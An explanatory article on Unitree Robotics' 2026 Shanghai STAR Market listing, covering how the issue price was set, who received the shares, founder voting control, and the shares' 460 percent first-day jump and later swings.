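# Unitree's 2026 stock market listing

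## What is Unitree, and what happened on 19 August 2026?

Unitree Robotics is a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 19 August 2026 its shares began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. Nine days earlier Unitree had offered investors 40.45 million new shares, a tenth of its total after the sale, at 150.80 yuan (about $22) each. The sale raised 6.099 billion yuan, or $904 million according to ABC News' *Shares in Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree soar in Shanghai trading debut* (2026). The shares closed their first day 460 percent above the offer price (Gordon, 2026, *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*).

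Unitree is famous but small. It had 516 employees at the end of 2025, and its revenue that year was 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million), a little over half of it from humanoid robots. It files its official documents under its Chinese name, 宇树科技 (Yushu Keji).

### The sale and the market

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Until August, Unitree's shares belonged to its founder, an employee share scheme and 44 investment funds and companies. A holder who wanted to sell had to find a buyer privately. On an exchange, buyers and sellers set the price with each trade.

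The issue price is the price at which the company sells its new shares before trading begins, and the only one that brings it money. An investor who paid 150.80 yuan in the offering and sold at 900 yuan on the first day kept the difference, so the jump on 19 August added nothing to Unitree's funds. Earlier shareholders sold no shares in the offering, according to the official notice, 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股意向书提示性公告* (2026). After about 182 million yuan in fees, Unitree kept some 5.917 billion yuan, a figure also given in Ecns.cn's *Unitree Robotics unveils STAR Market IPO pricing* (2026).

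Before selling shares, a company must publish a prospectus disclosing its accounts, business and risks. Unitree's May 2026 draft, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (宇树科技, 2026), begins with a warning that companies on the STAR Market spend heavily on research, have unstable results and run a high risk of being removed from the exchange. To list there, a company must show that it is a technology business. Unitree easily met the requirements, with 20 Chinese invention patents against a minimum of seven, and 36 percent of its staff in research against a minimum of 10 percent.

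Unitree also had to meet a minimum size requirement, because some of its founder's shares carry ten votes each. The listing standard it chose for companies with such shares requires an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan. The extra votes give the founder, Wang Xingxing, about 65 percent of the votes after the offering, although he controls only about 31 percent of the shares, so new shareholders can outvote him on very few matters.

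### Market value and the two ratios

Market value is the share price times the total number of shares. Unitree has had 404.46 million shares since the offering, so the issue price valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion in the conversion by Huang and Hu (2026), in *Unitree Robotics Opens Subscriptions for Shanghai IPO*. This value includes shares whose holders have promised not to sell for a year or more. Only the shares that holders are free to sell, called the free float, can be traded on the exchange.

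Two ratios compare market value with what the company earns. The price-earnings ratio divides it by a year's net profit, and the price-sales ratio divides it by a year's revenue. In the issue announcement of 7 August, 宇树科技 (2026) gave both for the issue price, using the results for 2025:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 150.80 yuan × 404.46 million shares | 60.99 billion yuan |
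| Price-earnings ratio, net profit | 60.99 billion ÷ 278 million yuan | 219.23 |
| Price-earnings ratio, adjusted net profit | 60.99 billion ÷ 591 million yuan | 103.25 |
| Price-sales ratio | 60.99 billion ÷ 1.699 billion yuan | 35.89 |

Unitree's price-earnings ratio of 219 means its market value equals 219 years of profits at the 2025 level. Buyers paying that much expect profits to grow, and the ratio is a rough measure of how much growth they expect. It rises in proportion to the share price, so a 460 percent increase in the price multiplies the ratio by 5.6.

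The ratio depends heavily on which profit figure is used. Adjusted net profit leaves out one-off gains and losses, and Chinese companies must report it alongside ordinary net profit. Unitree's adjusted profit for 2025 was more than twice its ordinary profit, mainly because the ordinary figure included a non-cash cost of 349 million yuan for shares issued to the employee scheme at a nominal price. The headline ratio in the announcement uses whichever profit is lower, so press reports give 219 and seldom 103, the ratio based on adjusted profit. The announcement also gives a lower pair, 197.31 and 92.92, but those use the number of shares before the offering.

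### From a student project to national television

Wang was born in 1990 in Ningbo, a city in the same province as Hangzhou. As a first-year engineering student, he built a small two-legged robot from about 200 yuan of parts. For his master's degree at Shanghai University, he spent around 20,000 yuan on a four-legged robot called XDog. He designed its motor electronics himself. XDog became popular online and drew enquiries from buyers and investors. By then Wang had taken a job at the drone maker DJI, which he left after two months to start a company.

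He registered Unitree on 26 August 2016 as its sole owner. The registered capital was 100,000 yuan, and according to the company's draft prospectus, he did not pay in the first 30,000 until April 2018. In its early years the company was short of money and sometimes struggled to pay its staff.

Unitree's first products were quadruped robots, four-legged machines often called robot dogs. The Laikago came out in 2017, the AlienGo in 2019 and the cheaper A1 in 2020. Unitree turned to consumers with the Go1 in 2021 and to industrial users, who send such robots to inspect plants or help at fires, with the B1 in 2022. Their successors, the Go2 and the B2, followed in 2023.

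Unitree released its first humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot, the H1, in August 2023. It is about 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. The much smaller G1, at about 132 cm and 35 kg, followed in May 2024, and Unitree began selling a mass-production version that August for about $16,000. Unitree says the G1 was the world's best-selling humanoid in 2024 and 2025. Two more models, the light R1 and the full-size H2, came out in the second half of 2025.

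Claims of that kind rest on shipments, the number of robots a maker delivers in a given period. Research firms usually estimate shipments from company figures, but they do not all count the same machines, so two counts of "humanoids" can differ without either being wrong. Unitree reports more than 5,500 humanoids for 2025 and states that this number excludes two-armed robots on wheels. However, the same prospectus lists a wheeled model, the G1-D, as a humanoid robot.

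The industry calls its field embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Unitree divides the software into two parts and likens them to parts of the human brain. Motion control, the "cerebellum", keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints. The task model, the "brain", interprets a scene or an instruction and decides what to do. A backflip requires excellent motion control, and tidying a kitchen the robot has never seen requires a task model as well.

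Motion control made Unitree famous. In early 2025, 16 H1 robots danced at the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year broadcast that Gordon describes as China's most-watched television show. A year later, 24 G1s and one H2 performed martial arts there, including somersaults and a drunken-boxing routine. In 2025, Wang also attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping, where he was the youngest person in the front row. Jack Ma of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek were there too.

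Investors' valuations of Unitree rose steeply over the same period. In January 2024 an arm of the delivery company Meituan paid 248 million yuan for 8 percent of Unitree, implying a value of about 3.1 billion yuan. That August a state-backed robotics fund bought in at a price implying 3.8 billion. The next funding round, in June 2025, valued the company at 12.7 billion, and the issue price in August 2026 valued it at 61 billion. Very fast sales growth explains part of the increase. But in its draft prospectus, Unitree closely links the growth in its results to the worldwide surge of interest in embodied AI from early 2025, and warns that this interest has begun to cool.

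### The road to the listing

When a company applies to list on the STAR Market, the exchange reviews the application by questioning the company and holding a vote of its listing committee. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, then decides whether to register the offering. An investment bank, called the sponsor, prepares the company beforehand and manages the sale. Unitree's sponsor was CITIC Securities, which owned 4.49 percent of Unitree before the offering through one of its funds and a subsidiary.

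- July 2025: Unitree began its preparation with CITIC Securities.
- 20 March 2026: the exchange accepted the application, and Unitree published its first prospectus.
- 1 June: the exchange's listing committee approved the application, 73 days after accepting it.
- 2 July: the regulator announced that it had approved the registration.
- 30 July: Unitree launched the offering.
- 6 August: Unitree and CITIC set the issue price, a day after collecting bids from professional investors.
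- 10 August: investors subscribed for shares, with payment due two days later.
- 19 August: trading began.

Some coverage confuses these steps. In March, Zhang wrote in *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* that the exchange had "approved" the IPO, when it had only accepted the application for review. Zhang correctly reported that Unitree was then seeking about 4.2 billion yuan, but at the price set in August it raised about 1.9 billion more.

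China Daily's *China's Unitree clears STAR market listing review in record 73 days* (2026) describes the review as among the fastest in China that year, though its headline calls the time a record. The regulator's approval was valid for 12 months, according to China Daily's *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO* (2026), and Unitree was trading within seven weeks. It took five months to go from the accepted application to the first trade.

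Official approval, even when it comes quickly, is not a legal endorsement of the shares, though it can look like one. The prospectus states that no decision by the regulator or the exchange guarantees the accuracy of the company's disclosures or the value of the investment, and that investors bear the risk of a fall in the price.

### What was "first" about it

Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) describes Unitree as the first humanoid robot maker on the A-share market, where mainland companies' shares trade in yuan in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Unitree was the first to list in mainland China but not in China as a whole, because UBTech, another large Chinese maker of humanoids, had listed in Hong Kong in late 2023. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own exchange, currency and listing rules.

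Unitree's own paperwork shows the same thing. When the company had to compare its valuation with those of similar listed companies, it named two, UBTech and the robot maker Dobot, and both trade in Hong Kong. The novelty for investors was access. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar quoted by ABC News, said the listing gives mainland investors "direct exposure to one of the sector's leading companies". It also gave the mainland market its first daily price for a humanoid robot maker, which Huang and Hu expected to be the benchmark for the rest of the sector.

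## How was the share price set, and who received the shares?

Unitree and its sponsor, CITIC Securities, set the issue price at 150.80 yuan after a single day of bidding by professional investors on 5 August. Ordinary investors had no say in the price but could apply for shares at that price in a lottery five days later. Applications came from 9.78 million accounts.

### From 12,161 bids to one price

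Only institutions could bid: fund managers, insurers, brokers, trust companies, foreign investors licensed to buy Chinese shares, and some private funds. Under the rules Unitree published on 31 July, most of them had to hold at least 60 million yuan of Shanghai-listed shares, averaged over 20 trading days. Each institution had to write its own research report on Unitree, with a valuation model and a recommended price or price range. The top of the range could be at most 20 percent above the bottom, and in principle the institution had to bid within it. Each bid consisted of a price and a quantity between 500,000 and 12.5 million shares.

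The calculation then went as follows, by the account that 宇树科技 (2026) gave in the issue announcement of 7 August:

1. CITIC received bids from 367 institutions on behalf of 12,161 funds and other accounts. Prices ran from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan, and the bids added up to 73.7 billion shares.
2. It threw out the bids of 20 funds. Six had failed the paperwork check, and the rules barred the other 14 from receiving shares.
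3. Unitree and CITIC ranked the remaining bids by price and removed the top of the list: every bid above 152.94 yuan, and the bids at exactly 152.94 for fewer than 5 million shares. This cut 452 funds with 2.99 percent of the shares bid for, just inside the limit of 3 percent. Those funds could not buy in the lottery either.
4. From what was left they calculated four figures, two averages and two medians (a median is the middle bid).
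5. They agreed on a price below the lowest of the four.

| Remaining bidders | Weighted average (yuan) | Median (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| All institutions | 152.1538 | 152.3900 |
| Mutual funds, pension and social security funds, insurers and licensed foreign investors | 152.2667 | 152.4300 |

The lowest figure, 152.1538 yuan, was the price cap, and the issue price was 0.9 percent below it. A company may be able to exceed the cap if it discloses this, since the announcement has an entry, marked "no" for Unitree, for the percentage by which the issue price exceeds the cap.

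### Why the bids were so close together

The institutions disagreed much less than the full range of bids, from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan, suggests. Funds that bid at least 150.80 yuan and were not excluded for bidding too high accounted for 67.8 billion of the 73.7 billion valid shares, so 92 percent of the bidding by volume fell between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan, a band 1.4 percent wide. The average bids for different kinds of institution, which 宇树科技 (2026) also published, were similarly close, at 152.17 yuan for fund managers, 152.34 for brokers and 152.42 for insurers.

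The rules explain much of this. Every successful bidder pays the same issue price, so a fund that bid 152.90 yuan paid 150.80. Bidding higher therefore doesn't change what a fund pays, but a fund whose bid lands in the top 3 percent gets no shares. The 637 funds that bid under 150.80 yuan also got none. Bids from futures companies averaged 150.13 yuan, below the issue price. To get shares, a fund had to bid within a narrow range that depended on what everyone else bid.

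So a fund does best to bid close to what it expects the other funds to bid, whatever its own valuation. If one fund had valued Unitree at 160 yuan a share and another at 500, both would have done best to bid about 152. They had reason to want the shares at that price, because new shares on mainland exchanges had risen by an average of 276 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *宇树科技科创板申购火爆，中签率仅0.018%，首日盈利或逾20万元*.

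It is harder to explain why more than 300 institutions all bid close to 152 yuan, since the obvious public information implied a much lower price. Unitree had said it needed 4.2 billion yuan and would sell a tenth of its shares. In *宇树科技8月7日网上路演 定价与估值受关注*, 郑 (2026) used those figures to calculate a market value of about 42 billion yuan and a price of just over 100 yuan a share. Unitree and CITIC had also scheduled meetings with institutions on 31 July and 3 August, but the rules forbade them to forecast the trading price at those meetings. Whatever reference point the bidders shared, 150.80 yuan is weak evidence of what each of them thought Unitree was worth.

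### How expensive was the issue price?

The issue price valued Unitree at 219 times its 2025 net profit, 103 times its adjusted net profit and 35.9 times its revenue. The announcement compares these ratios with two averages. The average price-earnings ratio of Unitree's official industry was 38.56 over the month before the bidding. The average price-sales ratio of UBTech and Dobot, the two listed companies that Unitree considers most like itself, was 19.74. Neither company made a profit in 2025, so they have no price-earnings ratios to compare. The table shows what one Unitree share would have cost at each of these two averages.

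| Yardstick | Ratio | Implied price per Unitree share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average, applied to net profit | 38.56 | about 27 yuan |
| Industry average, applied to adjusted net profit | 38.56 | about 56 yuan |
| UBTech and Dobot, applied to revenue | 19.74 | about 83 yuan |
| Actual issue price | | 150.80 yuan |

The industry average is a poor comparison for Unitree. According to its draft prospectus, the company is officially classified under general equipment manufacturing, in a catch-all category for equipment "not listed elsewhere". Probably few companies in that industry have increased their revenue more than tenfold in two years, as Unitree did.

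Unitree was also expensive compared with other robot makers, which is a fairer comparison. UBTech had more revenue than Unitree in 2025, at 2.0 billion yuan, but its market value on the day of the bidding was only 38.8 billion, less than two-thirds of Unitree's at the issue price. Unitree's profits are one reason to pay more for it. 郑 lists a third Hong Kong robotics company, 仙工智能, worth about 5.5 billion yuan on revenue of about 440 million. Including it in the comparison would lower the average price-sales ratio from 19.7 to about 17.

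Unitree disclosed in the announcement that the issue price is above both averages and warned that the shares could fall as a result. It advised anyone who objects to the price or the way it was set not to take part in the offering.

### Three groups of buyers

Unitree divided its 40.45 million new shares among strategic investors, institutions whose bids had qualified, and members of the public chosen by lottery. The strategic investors were companies and funds that Unitree had selected in advance. They agreed to buy at whatever price the bidding produced and to keep the shares for at least a year.

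| Group | Planned shares | Final shares | Final part of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 8.09 million | 8.09 million | 20% |
| Institutions | 25.89 million | 22.65 million | 56% |
| Public lottery | 6.47 million | 9.71 million | 24% |

The last two rows changed because of a rule that moves shares from institutions to the public when public demand is high. If the public applies for more than 50 times the shares on offer to it, institutions give up 5 percent of all the shares outside the strategic part. Above 100 times, they give up 10 percent, the maximum. Public applications for Unitree came to 8,289 times the planned amount, so the maximum applied and 3.24 million shares moved to the public. Institutions still received more than twice as many shares as the public.

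### The lottery

To enter the draw, investors needed permission to trade on the STAR Market and an average of at least 10,000 yuan of Shanghai-listed shares over the 20 trading days to 6 August. Every 5,000 yuan of those holdings let them apply for one lot of 500 shares, up to 12 lots (宇树科技, 2026). Each lot received a number, and each number drawn gave the right to buy 500 shares for 75,400 yuan.

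Press reports give two very different figures for how oversubscribed the lottery was, more than 8,000 times and about 5,500. Both are right. The exact totals in 宇树科技 allow a check:

- Before the transfer from institutions: 53,636,986,500 shares applied for ÷ 6,471,000 on offer = 8,289 times.
- After the transfer: 53,636,986,500 ÷ 9,707,000 = 5,526 times.

The second figure gives applicants' actual odds of winning any one lot. It matches the official success rate of 0.0181 percent and the rate of about one in 5,500 in Gasgoo's *19,414 Winning Numbers, Unitree Robotics Announces Lottery Results* (2026). The average account applied for about 11 lots, so roughly one account in 500 won something.

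Both figures overstate how much money investors had ready for Unitree shares, because they paid only if they won shares, two days after applying. Someone with 60,000 yuan of other shares could apply for 6,000 Unitree shares, worth 904,800 yuan, without having the cash. The public's applications totaled about 8.1 trillion yuan on paper.

The number of accounts that applied is a better measure of interest. Unitree told Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, that 9.78 million accounts applied, the most for any offering since the STAR Market opened. The previous record was 9.43 million, for the memory chip maker CXMT, according to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026). Unitree beat it by less than 4 percent, which suggests that most of these people apply for large new issues in general and were not drawn by robots. CXMT's applicants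 had a success rate of about 0.47 percent, roughly 26 times that of Unitree's. Since the two offerings had nearly equal numbers of applicants, the likely reason is that Unitree offered the public far fewer shares.

If Unitree's shares matched the year's average first-day gain of 276 percent, one winning lot would gain about 208,000 yuan. At the STAR Market's average for the year, 467 percent, it would gain about 352,000 yuan. Some winners had already decided to sell. One told the same newspaper that she would keep 100 of her 500 shares, and another planned to sell all of their shares and buy a car.

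### The institutions

Institutional investors bid for 2,761 times the number of shares planned for them, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That figure includes bids below the issue price. The announcement counts only qualifying bids and gives 2,618 times the planned number. After the transfer of shares to the public, the qualifying bids came to about 2,990 times the institutional shares that remained.

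At that ratio, a fund that bid for the maximum of 12.5 million shares, worth 1.9 billion yuan, would receive about 4,200 shares on average, worth about 630,000 yuan. Institutions did not pay in advance either, but the rules barred a fund from bidding more than its total assets.

Many of these buyers were quantitative funds, which trade using computer models. *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* reports that the ten private fund managers with the most participating funds were all quantitative firms, and that together they entered 1,473 funds, more than half of the private total. Liang Wenfeng's two firms, High-Flyer and Jiuzhang, received the largest allocation of any private manager. His AI company, DeepSeek, bought shares separately as a strategic investor.

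### The strategic investors

Strategic investors bought 8.09 million shares for 1.22 billion yuan. They accepted a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, in exchange for a guaranteed allocation.

| Investor | Amount (million yuan) | Lock-up from listing |
|---|---|---|
| Employee plan 1 | 204.5 | 12 months |
| National social security fund (three portfolios) | 140.8 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek | 140.8 | 36 months |
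| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 136.2 | 12 months |
| China Southern Power Grid's finance arm | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent affiliate) | 136.2 | at least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment | 122.0 | 24 months |
| Employee plan 2 | 67.0 | 36 months |

Tencent already owned Unitree shares through another company. Tencent's affiliate therefore cannot sell its shares until 12 months after the listing or 36 months after Tencent first acquired shares, whichever is later.

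The exchange's rules required CITIC, as the sponsor of an offering this large, to buy 2 percent of it through a subsidiary, up to 1 billion yuan. CITIC had to hold those shares for two years, so it stood to lose money on them if it set the price too high. This incentive to avoid overpricing was weakened because CITIC's fund and subsidiary already owned a much bigger stake, bought before the offering at far lower prices.

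The two employee plans together were the largest strategic buyer and bought 271.5 million yuan of shares. The first pools money from 161 managers and key employees. The second pools money from ten, who put in an average of 6.7 million yuan each and may not sell for three years.

Unitree says it chose the corporate investors for their value to its business. According to its announcement, it wanted customers who would give its robots priority when other conditions were equal, AI companies that could do joint research, and large groups that could help it gain access to their industries. An oil company, a power grid operator and a telecoms company fit the last description. DeepSeek signed a memorandum with Unitree on joint work in artificial general intelligence, general-purpose robots and large AI models. DeepSeek's lock-up is the longest of any outside investor's, but its shares amount to 0.23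 percent of Unitree, so the purchase looks more like a sign of the partnership than a large bet on the company.

An and Huang (2026), in *Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion*, list Unitree's backers as including DeepSeek, the state-owned groups' investment arms, Meituan, Alibaba and the venture capital firm HongShan. The last three had invested before the offering, at much lower valuations. Meituan was the largest outside shareholder, with 9.65 percent, which the offering diluted to about 8.7 percent. A fund of DJI, the drone maker where Wang had briefly worked, agreed in 2018 to invest about 10 million yuan but withdrew the following year. 张 reports that the stake would have been worth about 3.7 billion yuan at the issue price.

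Lottery winners could sell their shares from the first day of trading. Institutions could sell 90 percent of theirs from that day but had to hold the rest for six months. The strategic investors and all earlier shareholders were also subject to lock-ups, which left a free float of about 30 million shares, or 7.4 percent of the company, on 19 August.

### Who controls the votes

Before the offering, Wang controlled 34.76 percent of Unitree's shares and 68.78 percent of its votes. He held 23.82 percent of the shares himself, and these carried 63.55 percent of the votes. The rest came from an employee shareholding vehicle he controls, which held 10.94 percent of the shares, with one vote per share.

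Only some of Wang's shares carry ten votes each. The published percentages imply that about 44 million of his 86.7 million shares do, so Unitree's 364 million shares carried about 761 million votes before the offering. The offering added 40.45 million shares with one vote each, which increased the number of shares by 11 percent but the number of votes by only 5 percent. Wang's voting power fell to 65.31 percent. The draft prospectus says "at most" 65.31 percent because it gave only a minimum size for the offering. Unitree sold exactly that minimum, so the figure is exact.

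With more than half the votes, Wang can pass any ordinary resolution alone. Special resolutions, which Chinese company law requires for steps such as increasing the share capital, need two-thirds of the votes cast. The offering reduced his share of the votes from just above two-thirds to just below it. This changes little in practice, because he still has two-thirds of the votes cast whenever the holders of about 2 percent of the votes stay away. The draft prospectus describes his influence over special resolutions as similarly decisive, and warns that his interests may differ from those of other shareholders, especially small ones.

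Newspapers reported that his direct and indirect holdings were worth either 18.3 or 20.4 billion yuan at the issue price. The higher figure is wrong because it applies his percentage stake from before the offering to the company's market value after it. Even the lower figure includes his interest in the employee vehicle, all of which will go to other employees over time, according to the draft prospectus. The shares he owns directly were worth about 13.1 billion yuan at the issue price.

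## Why did the shares jump 460% on the first day, and where have they gone since?

Unitree's first-day rise was almost exactly average for a new share on the STAR Market in 2026. The price then fell by more than half in two months and nearly doubled over the next four weeks. On 1 December it closed at about 746 yuan, 12 percent below the first day's close and almost five times the issue price.

### The first day

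Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan, the day's high and 629 percent above the issue price, valuing the company at 444.9 billion yuan (about $66 billion). They had fallen to 883.87 yuan by the midday break, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree shares surge in Shanghai humanoid robotics debut*, a summary of a Reuters report. They closed at 845 yuan, for a market value of 341.8 billion yuan ($50.7 billion in Liu and Zhang's conversion). Benchmark Chinese indexes fell 2 percent that day, so a rising market does not explain the jump.

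Some coverage confuses the opening and closing values. Gordon wrote after the close that Unitree was worth around $66 billion, its value at the opening. Dina (2026), in *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*, measures the rise to the first day's close but the fall from the opening price. From the close, the shares had fallen about 29 percent by then.

Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of Unitree shares on the first day, and 85 percent of the free float changed hands, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). That works out to an average price of about 903 yuan, so the average buyer had lost money by the close.

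Mainland rules do not let investors resell shares on the day they buy them, so nearly all the first-day sellers must have been lottery winners and institutions that had paid 150.80 yuan a share. Even if every lottery winner sold, the institutions must have sold more than three-quarters of the shares they were free to sell, two weeks after bidding for them.

An investor who won one lot of 500 shares in the share lottery had a paper gain of 474,600 yuan at the opening price. Ma (2026), in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*, calls this a record for an opening day under China's current listing system. At the close the gain was (845 − 150.80) × 500 = 347,100 yuan. 金融界's *宇树科技上市首日收涨460%* (2026) puts it at about 349,300 yuan, the same figure as a forecast published before trading began that morning. It also reports that one winner, who cried with joy in a video, had sold everything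 at the opening. A winner who held until the lowest point in October had a gain of about 126,600 yuan left.

### How much of the jump was peculiar to Unitree?

Gordon explains that regulators in mainland China try to keep issue prices low to protect small investors in case a new share fails to live up to the hype. Economists call the resulting gap between the issue price and the first day's market price underpricing. If underpricing is the main cause of first-day jumps, new shares should rise steeply whatever the company sells.

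*宇树科技上市首日，十大看点预测* (中新经纬, 2026) calculates the average first-day rise for the 93 companies that had listed in mainland China in 2026 by 11 August, and for the 14 of them on the STAR Market. The last column of the table below applies each average to Unitree's issue price.

| Listings in 2026 | Rise at first close | Unitree's price after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| All 93 mainland listings, average | 280% | 573 yuan |
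| 14 STAR Market listings, average | 463% | 849 yuan |
| CXMT, 27 July | 460% | about 845 yuan |
| Unitree, 19 August | 460% | 845 yuan |

The most useful comparison is CXMT, a chip maker that raised more than $8 billion, about nine times as much as Unitree. Its shares rose by the same percentage, and neither enthusiasm for robots nor a small offering can explain that rise.

The average first-day rise on the STAR Market accounts for all of Unitree's rise. Unitree closed 47 percent above the price it would have reached with the average rise for all mainland listings. The STAR Market is the fairer comparison because its companies share the same trading rules and focus on technology, but its average covers only 14 listings, whose results varied widely. Semight Instruments, issued at 81.88 yuan, reached 859.88 yuan at one point on its first day, while another of the 14 closed less than 64 percent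 up.

Unitree's issue price was already high relative to its profit and revenue, so it included some of the enthusiasm for robots. It was low only compared with what buyers on the exchange would pay. A 460 percent rise from that price therefore took more optimism than the same rise from a modest one.

Unitree had also added to that enthusiasm. Two days before the listing, it unveiled a humanoid called "Superman", which can jump two meters from a standing start and sprint at 12.66 meters per second, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). Both figures exceed the human records. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Liu and Zhang that scarcity and market sentiment were behind a "frenzied influx of capital". According to Humanoid.guide, Yan Kai, a partner at the venture capital firm Ivy Capital, said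 political and economic considerations were shaping the price more than conventional valuation models.

These explanations are plausible, but similar ones would fit CXMT, another national champion in a fashionable industry. General enthusiasm for Chinese technology probably explains why STAR Market shares rose more than others. There is little sign that interest in robots added much to Unitree's 460% gain.

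### Few shares could be traded

Unitree sold a tenth of its shares, but about a quarter of those could not be traded on the first day:

- Shares sold in the offering: 40.45 million.
- Minus the strategic investors' shares: 8.09 million.
- Minus the tenth of the institutions' 22.65 million shares that they had to keep for six months: 2.27 million.
- Free float: about 30.09 million, or 7.4 percent of Unitree's 404.46 million shares.

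In its listing announcement, Unitree (宇树科技) puts the float at 30,087,720 shares and warns that such a small float may make the shares hard to trade.

At the first day's close, the shares that could be traded were worth about 25 billion yuan, at a price that valued the whole company at 342 billion. Holders of the other 93 percent could not sell, even if they thought the price was too high. When there are few sellers, a fairly small amount of buying can raise a price a lot.

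Short selling might have held the price down. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. According to the listing announcement, investors could short Unitree from the first day, but they had to find shares to borrow, and the small float probably left few available. China Money Network's *Unitree’s 45% Stock Drop Raises Bubble Concerns in China’s IPO Market* (2026) reports that market experts see weak short selling as a reason overvalued Chinese shares can stay high for long periods.

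The small float explains the size of Unitree's price swings better than it explains the first-day rise, since CXMT rose just as much with far more shares for sale. By 1:30 p.m. on 26 October, for example, investors had traded more than 5.5 billion yuan of Unitree shares, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技股价大涨近12%* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of the free float. The trading rules also allowed large moves. STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days and can then rise or fall by up to 20 percent a day.

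### What Unitree gave up by selling at 150.80 yuan

If Unitree had sold its shares at the first day's closing price, it would have raised far more:

- Difference per share: 845 − 150.80 = 694.20 yuan.
- Difference for the whole offering: 694.20 × 40.45 million = about 28.1 billion yuan.
- Compared with the amount raised: 28.1 billion ÷ 6.1 billion = 4.6 times.

This overstates the loss, because nobody had offered Unitree 845 yuan a share. The highest institutional bid was 154.88 yuan, and selling every share at that price would have raised only 165 million yuan more. The bids were low partly because of the bidding rules, so a different kind of sale would have brought in more. But to get 845 yuan a share, Unitree would have had to sell 34 billion yuan of shares at once, some of them to strategic investors, who would have been unlikely to pay the full market price for locked-up shares.

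The shares also did not stay at their closing price. The same calculation gives a loss of about 10 billion yuan at the October low and about 24 billion at the 1 December price.

Even so, the shares have never traded below 2.7 times the issue price, so Unitree could very likely have raised more money or, if the rules had allowed a smaller offering, sold fewer shares. The earlier shareholders bore the loss, since they gave up a tenth of the company for 6.1 billion yuan. Unitree itself still raised more than it had originally sought.

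### The price since August

| Date (2026) | Price (yuan) | Market value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 444.9 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 341.8 |
| 20 August, close | 687 | 277.9 |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 | 239.3 |
| 2 September, during trading | below 550 | below 223 |
| 15 October, lowest price | 404.03 | 163.4 |
| 29 October, midday | 666 | 269.4 |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 327.2 |
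| 10 November, close | 761.01 | 307.8 |
| 23 November, close | 708 | 286.4 |
| 1 December, close | about 746 | about 302 |

The shares fell on each of the five trading days after the debut, then rose nearly 4 percent on 27 August (东方财富网, *尾盘突然拉升！连跌5日之后 宇树科技涨近4%*, 2026). The largest fall, 18.7 percent, came on the second trading day. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) called it a normal adjustment after an "extremely hot" offering. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, described the August decline as a return to rational pricing (Zhang, *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization*, 2026).

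The later price moves are hard to reconcile with "rational pricing". The price fell a further third between late August and 15 October, then rose 73 percent from that low by 26 October. In all, the shares lost half their value and regained most of the loss before Unitree published any new accounts. Its half-year revenue and profit were already public on the day it listed, and its next results came out on 28 October.

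On 26 October Unitree issued a warning of abnormal trading, as a company must when its shares outpace the market by a total of more than 30 percent over three trading days in a row. Its price-earnings ratio that day was 465, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Three days later the shares were down 4.3 percent at midday, at 666 yuan, after Unitree reported lower third-quarter profit.

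The rise resumed in November. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026) attributes the gain on 10 November to a rally in robot shares and to news that Apple researchers had published a control system for humanoids, tested on Unitree's G1, and that an arm of PetroChina was planning a joint venture in industrial robotics. Gasgoo also reports that Unitree had become the third most expensive share on the mainland market. That ranking is based on the price of a single share, which depends on how many shares a company has, so it doesn't measure the company's size.

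By 20 November the price had fallen back to about 590 yuan, 22 percent below its close on 10 November, during a sell-off across the mainland market. On Monday 23 November it rose by the daily limit of 20 percent, to 708 yuan. *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026) lists two government measures among the likely causes. On Sunday, regulators announced that investors borrowing to buy shares would need to put up less of their own money, and on Monday four government departments published a plan to encourage the use of robots in elderly care. Several other robotics shares also rose by their daily limits, while the STAR Market's composite index gained only 2.6 percent, so most of the rise was specific to robotics shares. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in the same article, attributed part of it to short-term speculation.

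On 30 November the shares rose almost 10 percent at one point, to just under 880 yuan, a new high for the rebound. The wider market is a better explanation for the rise than news about other companies' robots, since at midday Unitree was up 6.4 percent and the STAR Market's composite index was up 5.4 percent. 中国证券报's *宇树科技直线拉升，股价创本轮反弹新高* (2026) mentions a new UBTech humanoid and reports about robots from Samsung and Tesla.

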